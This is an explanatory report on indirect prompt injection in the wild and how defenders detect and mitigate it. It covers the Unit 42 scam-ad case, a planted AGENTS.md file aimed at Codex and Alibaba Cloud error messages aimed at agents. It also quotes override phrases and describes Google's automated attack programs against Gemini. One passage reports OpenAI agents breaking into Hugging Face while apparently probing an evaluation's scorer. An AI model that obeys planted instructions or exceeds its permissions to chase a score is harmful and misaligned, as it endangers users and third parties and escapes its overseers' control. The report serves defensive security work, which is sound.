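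The first people to use the attack outside research wanted something much more ordinary, such as a job or a good review. Kaspersky, an anti-virus company, reported in August 2024 that it had found planted instructions in job applicants' CVs and on websites, but no serious criminal use. A year later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, Nikkei Asia found academic preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries with hidden text telling any AI model reviewing the paper to be positive. One author claimed that the text was a trap for reviewers who secretly used AI. Zhicheng Lin, who identified 18 such manuscripts, rejected this defence because someone setting a trap would have no reason to ask for praise.

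Others have since hidden instructions for AI models in web pages, a court filing and CVs. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages, to add themselves to the memory of visitors' AI assistants. In July a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion containing instructions in tiny white text for any AI model to agree with him, and the court sanctioned him. A study published in May found hidden instructions in roughly 1 per cent of 196,682 CVs.

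People have used these attacks against systems they did not control, but the cases are much better evidence of intent than of effect. Nobody knows how many applicants got an interview because of white text. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported in May that prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no commercial reason to understate the number.

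### The scam advertisement

A more plainly criminal attempt came in December 2025. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text instructing any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, calls this the first reported real-world case of malicious indirect prompt injection against AI advertisement review.

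Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts by the scammer on one page. Some used zero-size text or text placed far off the screen, others encoded the instruction or repeated it in several languages, and a script added some only after the page had loaded. The scammer labelled the methods as numbered layers in the page's code. If an advertisement checker filtered out 23 of the attempts, the last might still reach the model.

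Unit 42's researchers say they know of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed advertisement checker, although their report's heading calls this case a "bypass". The report describes twelve cases and rates their severity by what the writer of the text intended rather than by what happened. It therefore rates a personal website that instructs AI agents to delete their database as critical, even though the text could do damage only if an agent had access to a database and permission to delete it.

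The report also gives percentages without counts, so readers can't tell how many cases it covers. Irrelevant output accounts for 28.6 per cent of attackers' aims, data destruction for 14.2 per cent and getting past content moderation for 9.5 per cent. Those figures would roughly fit 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, or 600, 300 and 200 out of 2,100. Palo Alto Networks also recommends several of its own products in the report, and these are easier to sell if the threat seems larger.

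### Two searches of the public web

Google got a better measure of how common the attack was by searching for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. It used a language model and then human reviewers to remove false alarms. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reported the results in April.

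Most of what Google found was harmless or self-interested. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI readers, such as an instruction to change tone. Others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business, or wanted to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were unsophisticated, and one was clearly a site owner's experiment.

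Security researchers published much better methods of stealing data in 2025, but Google found no significant number of attacks using them and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. This is mildly reassuring given the fear that criminals would quickly use published methods, although a few months is a short time to judge by.

Google also found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it did not give the starting number. The increase could be from 2,500 cases to 3,300, or from only 25 to 33, which could easily be chance. The two snapshots may also include different pages. The figure suggests growing interest, as Google says, but it is not a sound basis for a forecast.

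*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) estimates how common prompt injections are on the web. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Manual checks removed tutorials, news articles and other innocent mentions, leaving 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The paper's larger total of 15,387 can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because it includes results from two search services queried specifically for them.

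The number of pages also overstates the number of people involved. The 9,676 pages came from only 285 hosts, because a site owner who adds one instruction to a template puts it on every page. Site owners or operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections. Comments posted by visitors, the easiest way for a stranger to use someone else's website to attack its readers, accounted for under 2 per cent.

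Across all their sources, Khodayari and colleagues then sorted the injections by purpose. An injection could have more than one.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Identify visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the AI system's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
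| Improve someone's reputation or promote a product | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Data theft, which dominated the early warnings, is at the bottom, with fewer than one in a thousand.

The researchers tested the injections in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injections in up to 8 per cent of trials. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a heading from a hidden comment, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. Even 1 per cent could be enough for a thief whose page many agents visit, but the models in this test only wrote summaries, so an injection could do no more than spoil a summary.

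Both searches are much better at finding crude attacks than clever ones, because they rely on phrases that defenders already know and a careful thief would avoid. Google's scan also left out most social media, and neither search could cover private mailboxes, where Willison's attack on the mail assistant would take place. The low count of thefts is therefore good evidence that careless theft is rare on public pages, but weak evidence about skilled attackers.

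Forcepoint, another security company, searched the web at about the same time and, according to Help Net Security, found instructions to make a PayPal payment and to send money to a Stripe donation link. Unit 42 describes very similar cases, which may be the same pages, so adding the two reports together could count them twice. Forcepoint took identical wording on several websites as a sign of organised tooling. That is possible, but people also copy text from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of all injections, most of them nonsense or defensive notices.

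### Instructions planted for coding agents

Coding agents can install software, and many of them look for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers put instructions for agents working in that folder. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the file was disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines and was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack.

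The company's researchers do not know how the file got there, but a website is a plausible source. They point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user, and that operating systems don't require approval for a text file as they do for a downloaded program.

In the company's own tests, which usually used a harmless package that opened a calculator, Codex followed the file in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The researchers then wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code that redirected the agent's traffic and exposed the user's login token about half the time. Only the Codex file came from an attacker, so a table of real attacks should leave out the Claude Code file, which is a proof of concept.

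This case is still the closest match to the early predictions, because someone planted an instruction for an agent that could act on it, with a recognisably criminal purpose. But it involves a single file, and the company that reported it sells protection against such files.

Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Ox Security, another vendor, had analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October. The components included MCP servers, which connect AI applications to outside tools through a common standard, and *skills*, which are packages of instructions for agents. Ox found prompt injection or a similar manipulation of tool descriptions in 22 per cent of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and in 26 per cent of the skills.

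Those percentages are shares of what Ox flagged, not of everything it examined. The magazine doesn't give the number of flagged servers, so 22 per cent could mean 11 out of 50 or 1,100 out of 5,000. It also reports that 44 per cent of skills contained instructions to send data out, but plenty of legitimate software has to do that to work.

Ox has also made large claims before. In April 2026 it announced a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in MCP that could expose up to 200,000 installations. Anthropic dismissed this as expected behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Anthropic developed the standard, so it has its own interest in giving that answer.

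Snyk, which also sells security tools, gave a clearer count because it stated how many skills it had checked. It scanned 3,984 skills on ClawHub, a skills marketplace, and found critical security issues in 534. Human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious, about 2 per cent of those scanned. The count covers only one marketplace and doesn't show how many people installed the malicious skills.

Criminals are also starting to trade in indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes sellers developing and advertising tools and services for it on closed criminal forums. Proofpoint expects to see injections in calendar invitations and malicious advertisements within months. The forum listings are weaker evidence than an attack, since sellers can exaggerate, but the fact that they are developing these products suggests they expect buyers.

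### Ransomware, predicted 17 years early and ten months early

Extortion by encryption is the best-known example of an attack that was correctly predicted far too early for anyone to act on it. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described a virus that carries the attacker's *public key*, which can lock data but not unlock it. The virus creates a random key, encrypts the victim's files with it, then locks that key with the public one. Only the attacker's private key can undo this, and it never leaves the attacker, so a victim who takes the virus apart finds nothing that would unlock the files.

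An extortionist tried a similar attack in 1989, but the program used the same key to lock and unlock data, so experts could recover the key. Young and Yung's design removed this weakness by using public-key encryption. Criminals began using this method around 2006, but it became common only after CryptoLocker spread in 2013.

The cryptography had worked since 1996, but criminals lacked a convenient way to collect ransoms from strangers without being caught. CryptoLocker accepted bitcoin, which did not exist until 2009. The warning came 17 years before CryptoLocker but gave defenders no reason to act in any particular year, and many had not prepared by keeping offline backups.

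The prediction about AI-run ransomware came much closer to the event. Researchers at New York University built a prototype that used a language model to write its attack scripts as it ran. They estimated that a full run would cost about 70 cents in fees for a commercial model. During testing, they uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for checking. The security company ESET found it there and announced it in August 2025 as PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET suspected that it was a proof of concept, but many headlines treated it as a new criminal weapon.

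For about a week, then, many people believed that the lag was zero. A sample in a malware collection has not necessarily been used in an attack, and researchers who upload a prototype without a clear label can lead others to mistake it for a real attack.

The real case followed in June 2026. F-Secure (2026) describes an operation called JadePuffer in which an AI agent did the technical work of a ransomware attack. A person chose the target, set up the servers and supplied login details stolen in an earlier break-in. Nothing suggests that the attackers copied the New York prototype. The idea was fairly obvious by 2025, and better models had made it cheap to carry out. The lag was therefore only ten months mostly because the researchers published when the technology was already available, whereas Young and Yung published before the market was ready.

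### Why attackers prefer the crude version

Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated adversarial examples earlier, in December 2013, by changing images too slightly for a person to see, and thousands of papers followed. An attacker typically computes *gradients*, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, and then shifts every pixel in the direction that most worsens that answer. Confirmed criminal uses of this method are very hard to find.

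Most researchers required the altered image to look unchanged to a person, which made the research problem neat. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues could find few real attackers who need that. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

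Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made a related criticism in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), using evidence from industry. Phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which required no mathematics and no access to the detector's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to include the costs to both attackers and defenders in their threat models.

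From 2018, two people in China defeated the facial recognition on a local tax system, in a fraud recorded in the ATLAS catalogue. They used phones with hijacked cameras to feed the system videos made from photographs, then issued false invoices and collected about $77 million. The attack caused a confirmed loss, but the attackers bypassed the camera instead of calculating an adversarial example.

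The same reasoning explains much of the table. In Allodi and colleagues' model, a work-averse attacker adopts a new method only when the extra income justifies the effort. Hiding text in a CV takes a few seconds, and the applicant gets the whole benefit. For 25 years, website owners have known how to hide text from human readers by making it white, a trick they once used to fool search engines. Stealing data through an AI agent is harder because the thief has to guess which agent will read the page, what it can access and how it can send the data out. Fake login pages still work, so thieves have less reason to switch.

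People hide instructions for AI systems far more often when they have a direct stake in the system's judgment. About one CV in a hundred contained such instructions, compared with about eight web pages in a million. The two studies used different methods, but that can't easily explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

According to Google, criminals also weigh costs against benefits. It writes that injection used to be difficult and that compromised AI systems often failed to carry out the attacker's orders. Google expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. If this is right, the lag should shorten most for attacks on agents that handle money or install software.

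Researchers can answer the realism criticism in two ways. First, victims may not notice an attack that only makes a model misjudge something, so poor detection partly explains the lack of confirmed cases. Second, a method can turn out to have uses that its inventors did not foresee. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted gradient-based search to language models and produced strings of text that made commercial chatbots ignore their safety rules. Ten years of work on altered pictures of animals helped make this possible. Neither answer justifies claiming that criminals are about to use a method when an easier one does the same job.

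Demonstrations still appear much faster than real attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations from about ten days in July 2026. In one, a browser extension could take over Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and read the user's email, because Claude's extension did not check whether a click came from a person. An attacker who can persuade someone to install a malicious extension may already have simpler ways to steal from them.

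### Attackers whom the threat models left out

Proving that nobody predicted an attack is hard, because someone may have described it in an obscure forum post. Researchers already knew most of the techniques used against AI systems so far, but they often did not expect the people who used them. Greshake and colleagues wrote mainly about fraudsters, spies and propagandists, while the typical author of a prompt injection on the public web was a website owner trying to confuse a bot that was copying the site.

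In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages that contained instructions for his AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to provide the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the project's code and the instructions the agent was working under. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop using prompts for this purpose.

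No evidence has emerged that any agent complied, and one other user could not reproduce the behaviour. Still, many threat models would not have covered this message. A careful developer tells an agent to distrust strangers' emails and unknown websites, but this message came from a provider the developer was paying, over a connection with a valid certificate, in reply to the agent's own request. The Hacker News notes that a certificate proves where a response came from, but not that its instructions are safe to follow.

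The other surprise was a break-in with no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. F-Secure discusses the case alongside JadePuffer as an example of greater autonomy.

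AI safety researchers had warned for years that a system might pursue a test score by means its developers never intended. But threat models ordinarily start with an outsider who wants something from the victim. In this case, the attack came from another company's test that had got out of control, and Hugging Face had no obvious reason to include such a test in its list of possible attackers.

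## Turning a published attack into detection

To turn a published attack into a detector, defenders work out what traces the attack must leave, gather examples, write patterns or train a classifier, decide how suspicious something must look before they flag it, and measure how often the detector is wrong. With indirect prompt injection, the main difficulty is avoiding mistakes, because real attacks are rare and harmless text about them is common.

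### What the attacker cannot leave out

A good detector looks for something the attack requires. For example, extracting a model's last layer takes a huge number of odd queries, so a company can search its records for them. An indirect prompt injection needs an instruction somewhere an AI system will read it, though the attacker can choose the wording and the place.

An attacker doesn't have to hide the injected instructions. In the cases Unit 42 recorded, 37.8 per cent of the delivery methods were plain visible text, so a detector that searches only for invisible text would miss more than a third. A detector that searches only visible text would miss even more, because Khodayari and colleagues found about 70 per cent of injections in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends with the page). A detector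 therefore has to read everything the AI system reads.

### Gathering examples

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google turns published attacks into detection for its AI assistant in Gmail, Docs and similar products. Staff collect new attacks from Google's own testers, automated tests, outside researchers who report them for a reward, and public disclosures. They reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, and record its technique and likely effect. They then generate variants with a tool called Simula, train classifiers on some of them, and keep others for testing.

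Retraining takes time, so for an urgent threat the team can first add a *regular expression*, a pattern that matches any text of a certain form, such as "ignore" followed a few words later by "instructions". Afterwards the team simulates attacks on the products with the new defence switched on and then off. This is a sound way to measure what a defence adds, but Gavish gives no success rates. The test variants come from the same known attacks as the training variants, so a good score may only show that the detector recognises variants of those attacks.

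Khodayari and colleagues produced variants more simply, by swapping alternative verbs, targets and identities into typical phrases from papers and reports until they had thousands of phrases. They searched for them all at once with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, whose running time depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the number of phrases. They had considered machine-learning detectors, but running one on more than a billion pages would have cost too much, which is why large scans begin with crude patterns.

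### Google's scan and the harmless copies

Google's scan of Common Crawl, which turned up mostly pranks and self-promotion, worked in three stages. A program first searched for common injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of the suspicious text on the matching pages and assessed whether it fit the rest of the document. Finally, people checked the results.

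Gemini had to judge whether the text belonged because most pages that contain a typical injection phrase are not attacks. In early experiments, Google kept finding research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Publishing an attack adds to this problem because the paper contains an example, articles about the paper quote it, and each of these harmless copies matches the pattern that defenders wrote to catch the attack.

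Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem. Their phrases matched pages on 999 hosts, but only 285 of these had a confirmed injection. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, since a header would not normally contain such a phrase. For each match elsewhere, they checked whether the surrounding 1,000 characters worked as an instruction to a model or merely quoted or explained one. They judged only about 30 per cent of these matches to be instructions.

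Unit 42's report on real injections is hard to classify by that test. It is a harmless copy in that it quotes injections, but it opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. That notice is itself an instruction to AI systems on a web page. The researchers also advise readers not to give the page to an AI agent, presumably because a model might obey a quoted instruction by mistake. A detector that protects an agent may therefore be right to flag a tutorial, even though someone counting attackers has to exclude it.

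### A base-rate calculation

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one web page in a million is malicious, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of malicious pages but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a scan of a billion pages, it catches 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones but also flags 999,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Checking every flagged page, at a minute each, would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

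In general, if *π* is the share of pages that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless pages it flags, then the share of flags that are real is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

For half the flags to be real, *f* has to be about as small as *π*. Improving *t* hardly helps, because a perfect catch rate would add only ten pages to the 990 already caught.

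A second stage can help a great deal, but only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. The table compares two second stages that both keep 99 per cent of the malicious pages they receive. One wrongly keeps 0.1 per cent of the first stage's false alarms, and the other keeps a third.

| | Malicious pages | Harmless pages | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
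| Flagged by the first stage | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| Left after the better second stage | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| Left after the worse second stage | 980 | 333,333 | 0.3% |

People could review the 1,980 pages that the better stage leaves. For nine out of ten of the remaining flags to be real, the second stage could let through only about one in 9,000 false alarms. Developers have to measure this rate on pages that the first stage flagged, since a test on ordinary pages would include hardly any tutorials. A second stage that reacts to the same words as the first will make mistakes on the same pages. Gemini's question about whether the text looks out of place is useful because answering it requires different evidence.

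A rate of one malicious page in a million is plausible, because Khodayari and colleagues found injections of all kinds, many of them defensive, on about eight pages per million. The same detector's flags would be far more reliable on CVs. If one CV in a hundred contains hidden instructions, as the study of job applications found, about 91 per cent of the CVs it flags would actually contain them.

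Defenders can estimate *f* on real traffic by running a detector without letting it block anything and having people read a sample of the flags. They can't easily measure *t* this way. The detector in the illustration misses ten pages in a billion, so someone reading unflagged pages at random would have to read about 100 million to find one miss. Defenders instead plant known attacks and count how many the detector catches, but they learn little from this about attacks they don't know.

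### What recent evaluations found

Published tests suggest that the 0.1 per cent in the illustration is optimistic. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors: three they had trained themselves, two released prompt-injection detectors and two general safety filters. Their best detector had an F1 score above 0.98. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.) It flagged 1.2 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31 per cent of a set of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that touched on security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models.

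They also tried a simple list of keywords and patterns. It caught only 3.5 per cent of attacks but flagged 22.9 per cent of a larger set of harmless prompts on such topics, which is the kind of false alarm that Google described.

A classifier typically gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, and no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10 per cent of the 872 prompts. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem because some harmless prompts also got high scores. In one training run, the best detector gave almost a third of the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or higher.

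Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on lookalikes the researchers had written themselves, but reduced them much less on prompts from other sources. Shire and Kim chose these outside prompts to be difficult, so the 31 per cent false alarm rate does not predict how often the detector would interrupt ordinary users. It is more relevant to a security company, whose staff often write about attacks.

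In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared detectors on indirect injections. His own detector is a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input instead of the text. He also prompted a Llama model to judge the text, using several prompts on a smaller sample.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 0.4% |
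| LlamaGuard | 27% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI | 8% | 4.2% |
| Fomin's probe, strict threshold | 53% | 3.7% |
| Llama as judge, most cautious prompt | 11% | 1.4% |
| Llama as judge, most suspicious prompt | 93% | 18.9% |

Fomin works for the security company Zenity and was comparing his own method with rivals, but none of the results is flattering. The lowest false-alarm rate, 0.4 per cent, is still four times the rate in the illustration. With PromptGuard 2's figures and one malicious page in a million, a scan would produce nearly 11,000 false flags for each real one. (This is only a rough comparison, because Fomin didn't test the detectors on random web pages.)

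The results for Llama also matter for scans that use a language model as the second stage. The same model caught 11 or 93 per cent of the injections depending on how Fomin worded the request, and with the strictest prompt, it flagged 91 per cent of the harmless emails in one dataset. Google published neither its prompt for Gemini nor an error rate for any stage, so outsiders can't tell how many real injections Gemini discarded.

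### Reworded attacks

A detector trained on known attacks may learn only what those examples have in common. Fomin trained his probe on 18 datasets. In the usual test, on samples from the same datasets, it had a 99.6 per cent chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless text. When he left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on that dataset, the figure fell to 91.2 per cent.

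One of the datasets consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4 per cent when it did not. The probe had apparently learned, in part, what an Enron email looks like. The second figure is more realistic for the vendor of a mail assistant, whose customers' mail was not in any training set.

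Changing the subject of an attack can also hide it. Shire and Kim had a language model write new attacks in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming. One of their detectors caught at least 99 per cent of the medical, legal and financial attacks but only 43.5 per cent of the programming ones, which is a problem for anyone protecting a coding agent.

Disguised spelling caused fewer problems. Unit 42 describes attackers who put invisible characters between letters or replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same. Either method defeats a simple pattern. Shire and Kim's two neural detectors caught about 99 per cent of attacks disguised in these ways, but they had been trained on the same types of disguise, so the result doesn't measure how well they would detect a new type.

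*AlignSentinel* (2026) reports better generalisation. Its detector was trained only on the developers' own benchmark but remained accurate on two outside ones. This is encouraging, although an unfamiliar benchmark can still contain familiar types of attack.

Anyone can download several of these detectors, so an attacker can also run one privately and reword an attack until it passes. The defender sees only the final version. A vendor that keeps its detector on its own servers can watch for customers who submit one variant after another, but smaller companies then can't use the detector to protect themselves. Neither Shire and Kim nor Fomin tested attackers who adapt to the detector, so the catch rates they report would probably be lower against a determined attacker.

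### Sharing what defenders find

*Threat intelligence* is information that companies share about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reviews the sources available for AI and rates MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and the AI Incident Database as the most mature. The incident database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but it also covers accidents, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, listed only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports.

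Shared examples of attacks vary in quality too. Krawczyk and colleagues relay ratings by the security company HiddenLayer, which advises against several prompt-injection datasets because they lack labels or repeat the same narrow attacks. Poor data quality can't fully explain why Fomin's probe did worse on unfamiliar datasets, because its accuracy fell by 18 points on Qualifire, which HiddenLayer recommends, and by 20 on Mosscap, which HiddenLayer doesn't.

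Security tools can act most easily on *indicators of compromise*, evidence that a system or file may be compromised or malicious. The usual ones are internet addresses and file hashes, which work for some attacks on AI systems. For example, the security company ReversingLabs found malicious model files on Hugging Face, and anyone with the hashes can check whether they have downloaded the same files. But an attacker can change a file's hash by changing a single byte, so Krawczyk and colleagues suggest adapting methods from malware analysis that give similar files similar fingerprints.

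Addresses and hashes are poor ways to identify a prompt injection. An attacker can move the same text to a new address within minutes. Unit 42 shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange such information, and published a list of 16 websites and pages and three payment links. A company that blocked everything on the list would also block a blogger's essay on accessibility settings, which contains a hidden joke telling AI systems to print "cabbage" five million times.

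Defenders could instead share the wording of known injections. Since a few dozen templates account for nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, a short list would catch most of the crude ones. But it would also match every article that quotes those templates, and attackers could use a published list to learn which phrases to avoid.

Defenders don't yet have agreed indicators to share for poisoned data and altered models. Krawczyk and colleagues name some candidates, including suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and modified training scripts, but leave defining and testing them to future work. A company that discovers a backdoor in a model can publish the file's hash, but it has no standard way to describe the backdoor so that another company could look for it in a different model.

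## Turning a published attack into mitigation

A detector gives no protection against the attacks it misses, so defenders also change the system itself. They can remove one of the attack's preconditions, train the model to resist the attack, or limit what an attacker gains when the model fails. The vendor of the mail assistant, for instance, could take away its ability to send mail, train its model to ignore commands in messages, or let it write only to addresses the user has chosen.

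### Removing a precondition

After researchers warned them about expired domains, the maintainers of image datasets added integrity checks. The list of web addresses includes a cryptographic hash of each picture, which changes if even one pixel does. A developer's program hashes each picture it downloads and discards any whose hash doesn't match the one in the list. Someone who buys an expired domain can still put any picture there, but has no practical way to make a different picture with the same hash. Disguising the poison doesn't help the attacker, because the check rejects any picture that has changed.

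A matching hash shows only that the picture has not changed since the maintainer computed the hash. If an attacker posts a poisoned picture before the maintainer collects it, its hash will match. The same is true of text, so hashes would not have kept out the 250 planted documents that were enough to give a language model a backdoor. Old datasets are also hard to repair, because a maintainer who kept no copies has to compute the hashes from the pictures online now, some of which an attacker may already have replaced.

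Developers also have a reason to skip the check, because it shrinks the dataset. Websites resize and compress pictures for harmless reasons, and every picture they alter fails the check. A more tolerant fingerprint would keep those pictures but would also let through small malicious changes, and adversarial examples show that small changes can have large effects on a model.

The attack on a language model's last layer relied on an option that let customers adjust tokens' scores. OpenAI and Google later restricted that option. Without it, a customer sees a handful of numbers per prompt instead of around 100,000, and can't fill in the matrix whose rank reveals the model's width.

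This fix took effect for every customer at once, but it also made the API less useful, since customers can have harmless reasons to adjust scores, such as stopping a model from using a certain word. Anyone who extracted a layer before the change still has it. The fix also doesn't stop a rival from training a cheap imitation on the model's answers, because that requires only the text.

Nobody has found an equally clean way to stop a language model from following planted instructions, because the model processes instructions and data as one stream. Developers can train it to follow planted instructions less often, and then they have to measure the reduction.

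### Google's automated attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of attack programs that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. The company's testers found the first successful injections by hand but could not keep up with new versions.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the basic test for these attacks. Gemini is given an invented conversation in which the user mentions something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of their latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the private information to the attacker and fails if it only summarises the email.

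An attack program writes a hostile email, inserts it into a batch of conversations, observes how Gemini responds and uses the result to write a better one. It repeats this many times. Google uses three main methods:

- *Actor Critic* has one model write the email and another suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini was to take the action the attacker wants.
- *Beam Search* starts with a blunt request, adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that make success more likely.
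- *Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP) adapts a published method for making chatbots break their safety rules. It sees only Gemini's answers, not the probabilities behind them.

The published version of TAP scored each answer by how harmful it was. That didn't work here, because Gemini either leaks the passport number or doesn't, and a long series of failures gives the program little information about how to improve. Shi and colleagues instead counted how many edits would turn Gemini's answer into the command the attacker wanted. An answer that tries to send an email but leaves out the passport number then scores better than an ordinary summary, so the score improves as the attack gets closer to working.

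The attacker doesn't know the private information in advance, so the researchers developed each hostile text on one set of conversations and tested it on 500 others. They report the share of those 500 conversations in which the best text succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if Gemini issued a working command with the right address and the right information. This measure is sensible because a criminal would want one message that works on many people.

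In every setting, at least one attack method succeeded in more than 70 per cent of test conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0, and developing a highly successful attack text cost less than $10. To train Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks, the researchers used a fourth program to rewrite successful ones into many thousands of variants. For each successful attack, they produced a response that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked, then trained the model on these examples. They left out the calendar tool to test whether the model would also resist attacks through a tool it had not been trained on.

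The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the best text obtained a passport number. The researchers developed new attacks against each version.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

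Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47 per cent, but the figure is in percentage points. Beam Search raises it considerably, because the trained model almost always resisted that method's random tokens. Without Beam Search, the average reduction is 29 points. Attackers can choose their method, so the highest number in each column matters more than the average. By that measure, training roughly halved the danger through email and barely reduced it through the calendar.

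The researchers had 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model and only 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with these old attacks. Such a test shows whether a model has learned to resist known attacks, but testers need an *adaptive attack* to learn how it will cope with the next attacker. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat.

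The researchers also tried adding a warning after the untrusted text that told the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this cut TAP's success against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. Most of the credit belongs to the warning, since Gemini 2.0 with the same warning gave way only 10.8 per cent of the time. But a user may want an assistant to send their passport number to a travel agent, and a model that follows the warning would refuse. (All these tests were on the model alone. The public product has further safeguards.)

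### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences had been tested only against fixed attacks or general attack programs not adjusted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences with attacks adjusted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

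For each defence, the team chose the attack methods it thought most likely to work. One method uses gradients to find the tokens that most improve an attack. Another uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for writing successful attacks. A third resembles evolution, with a model repeatedly rewriting the best attempts so far. The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

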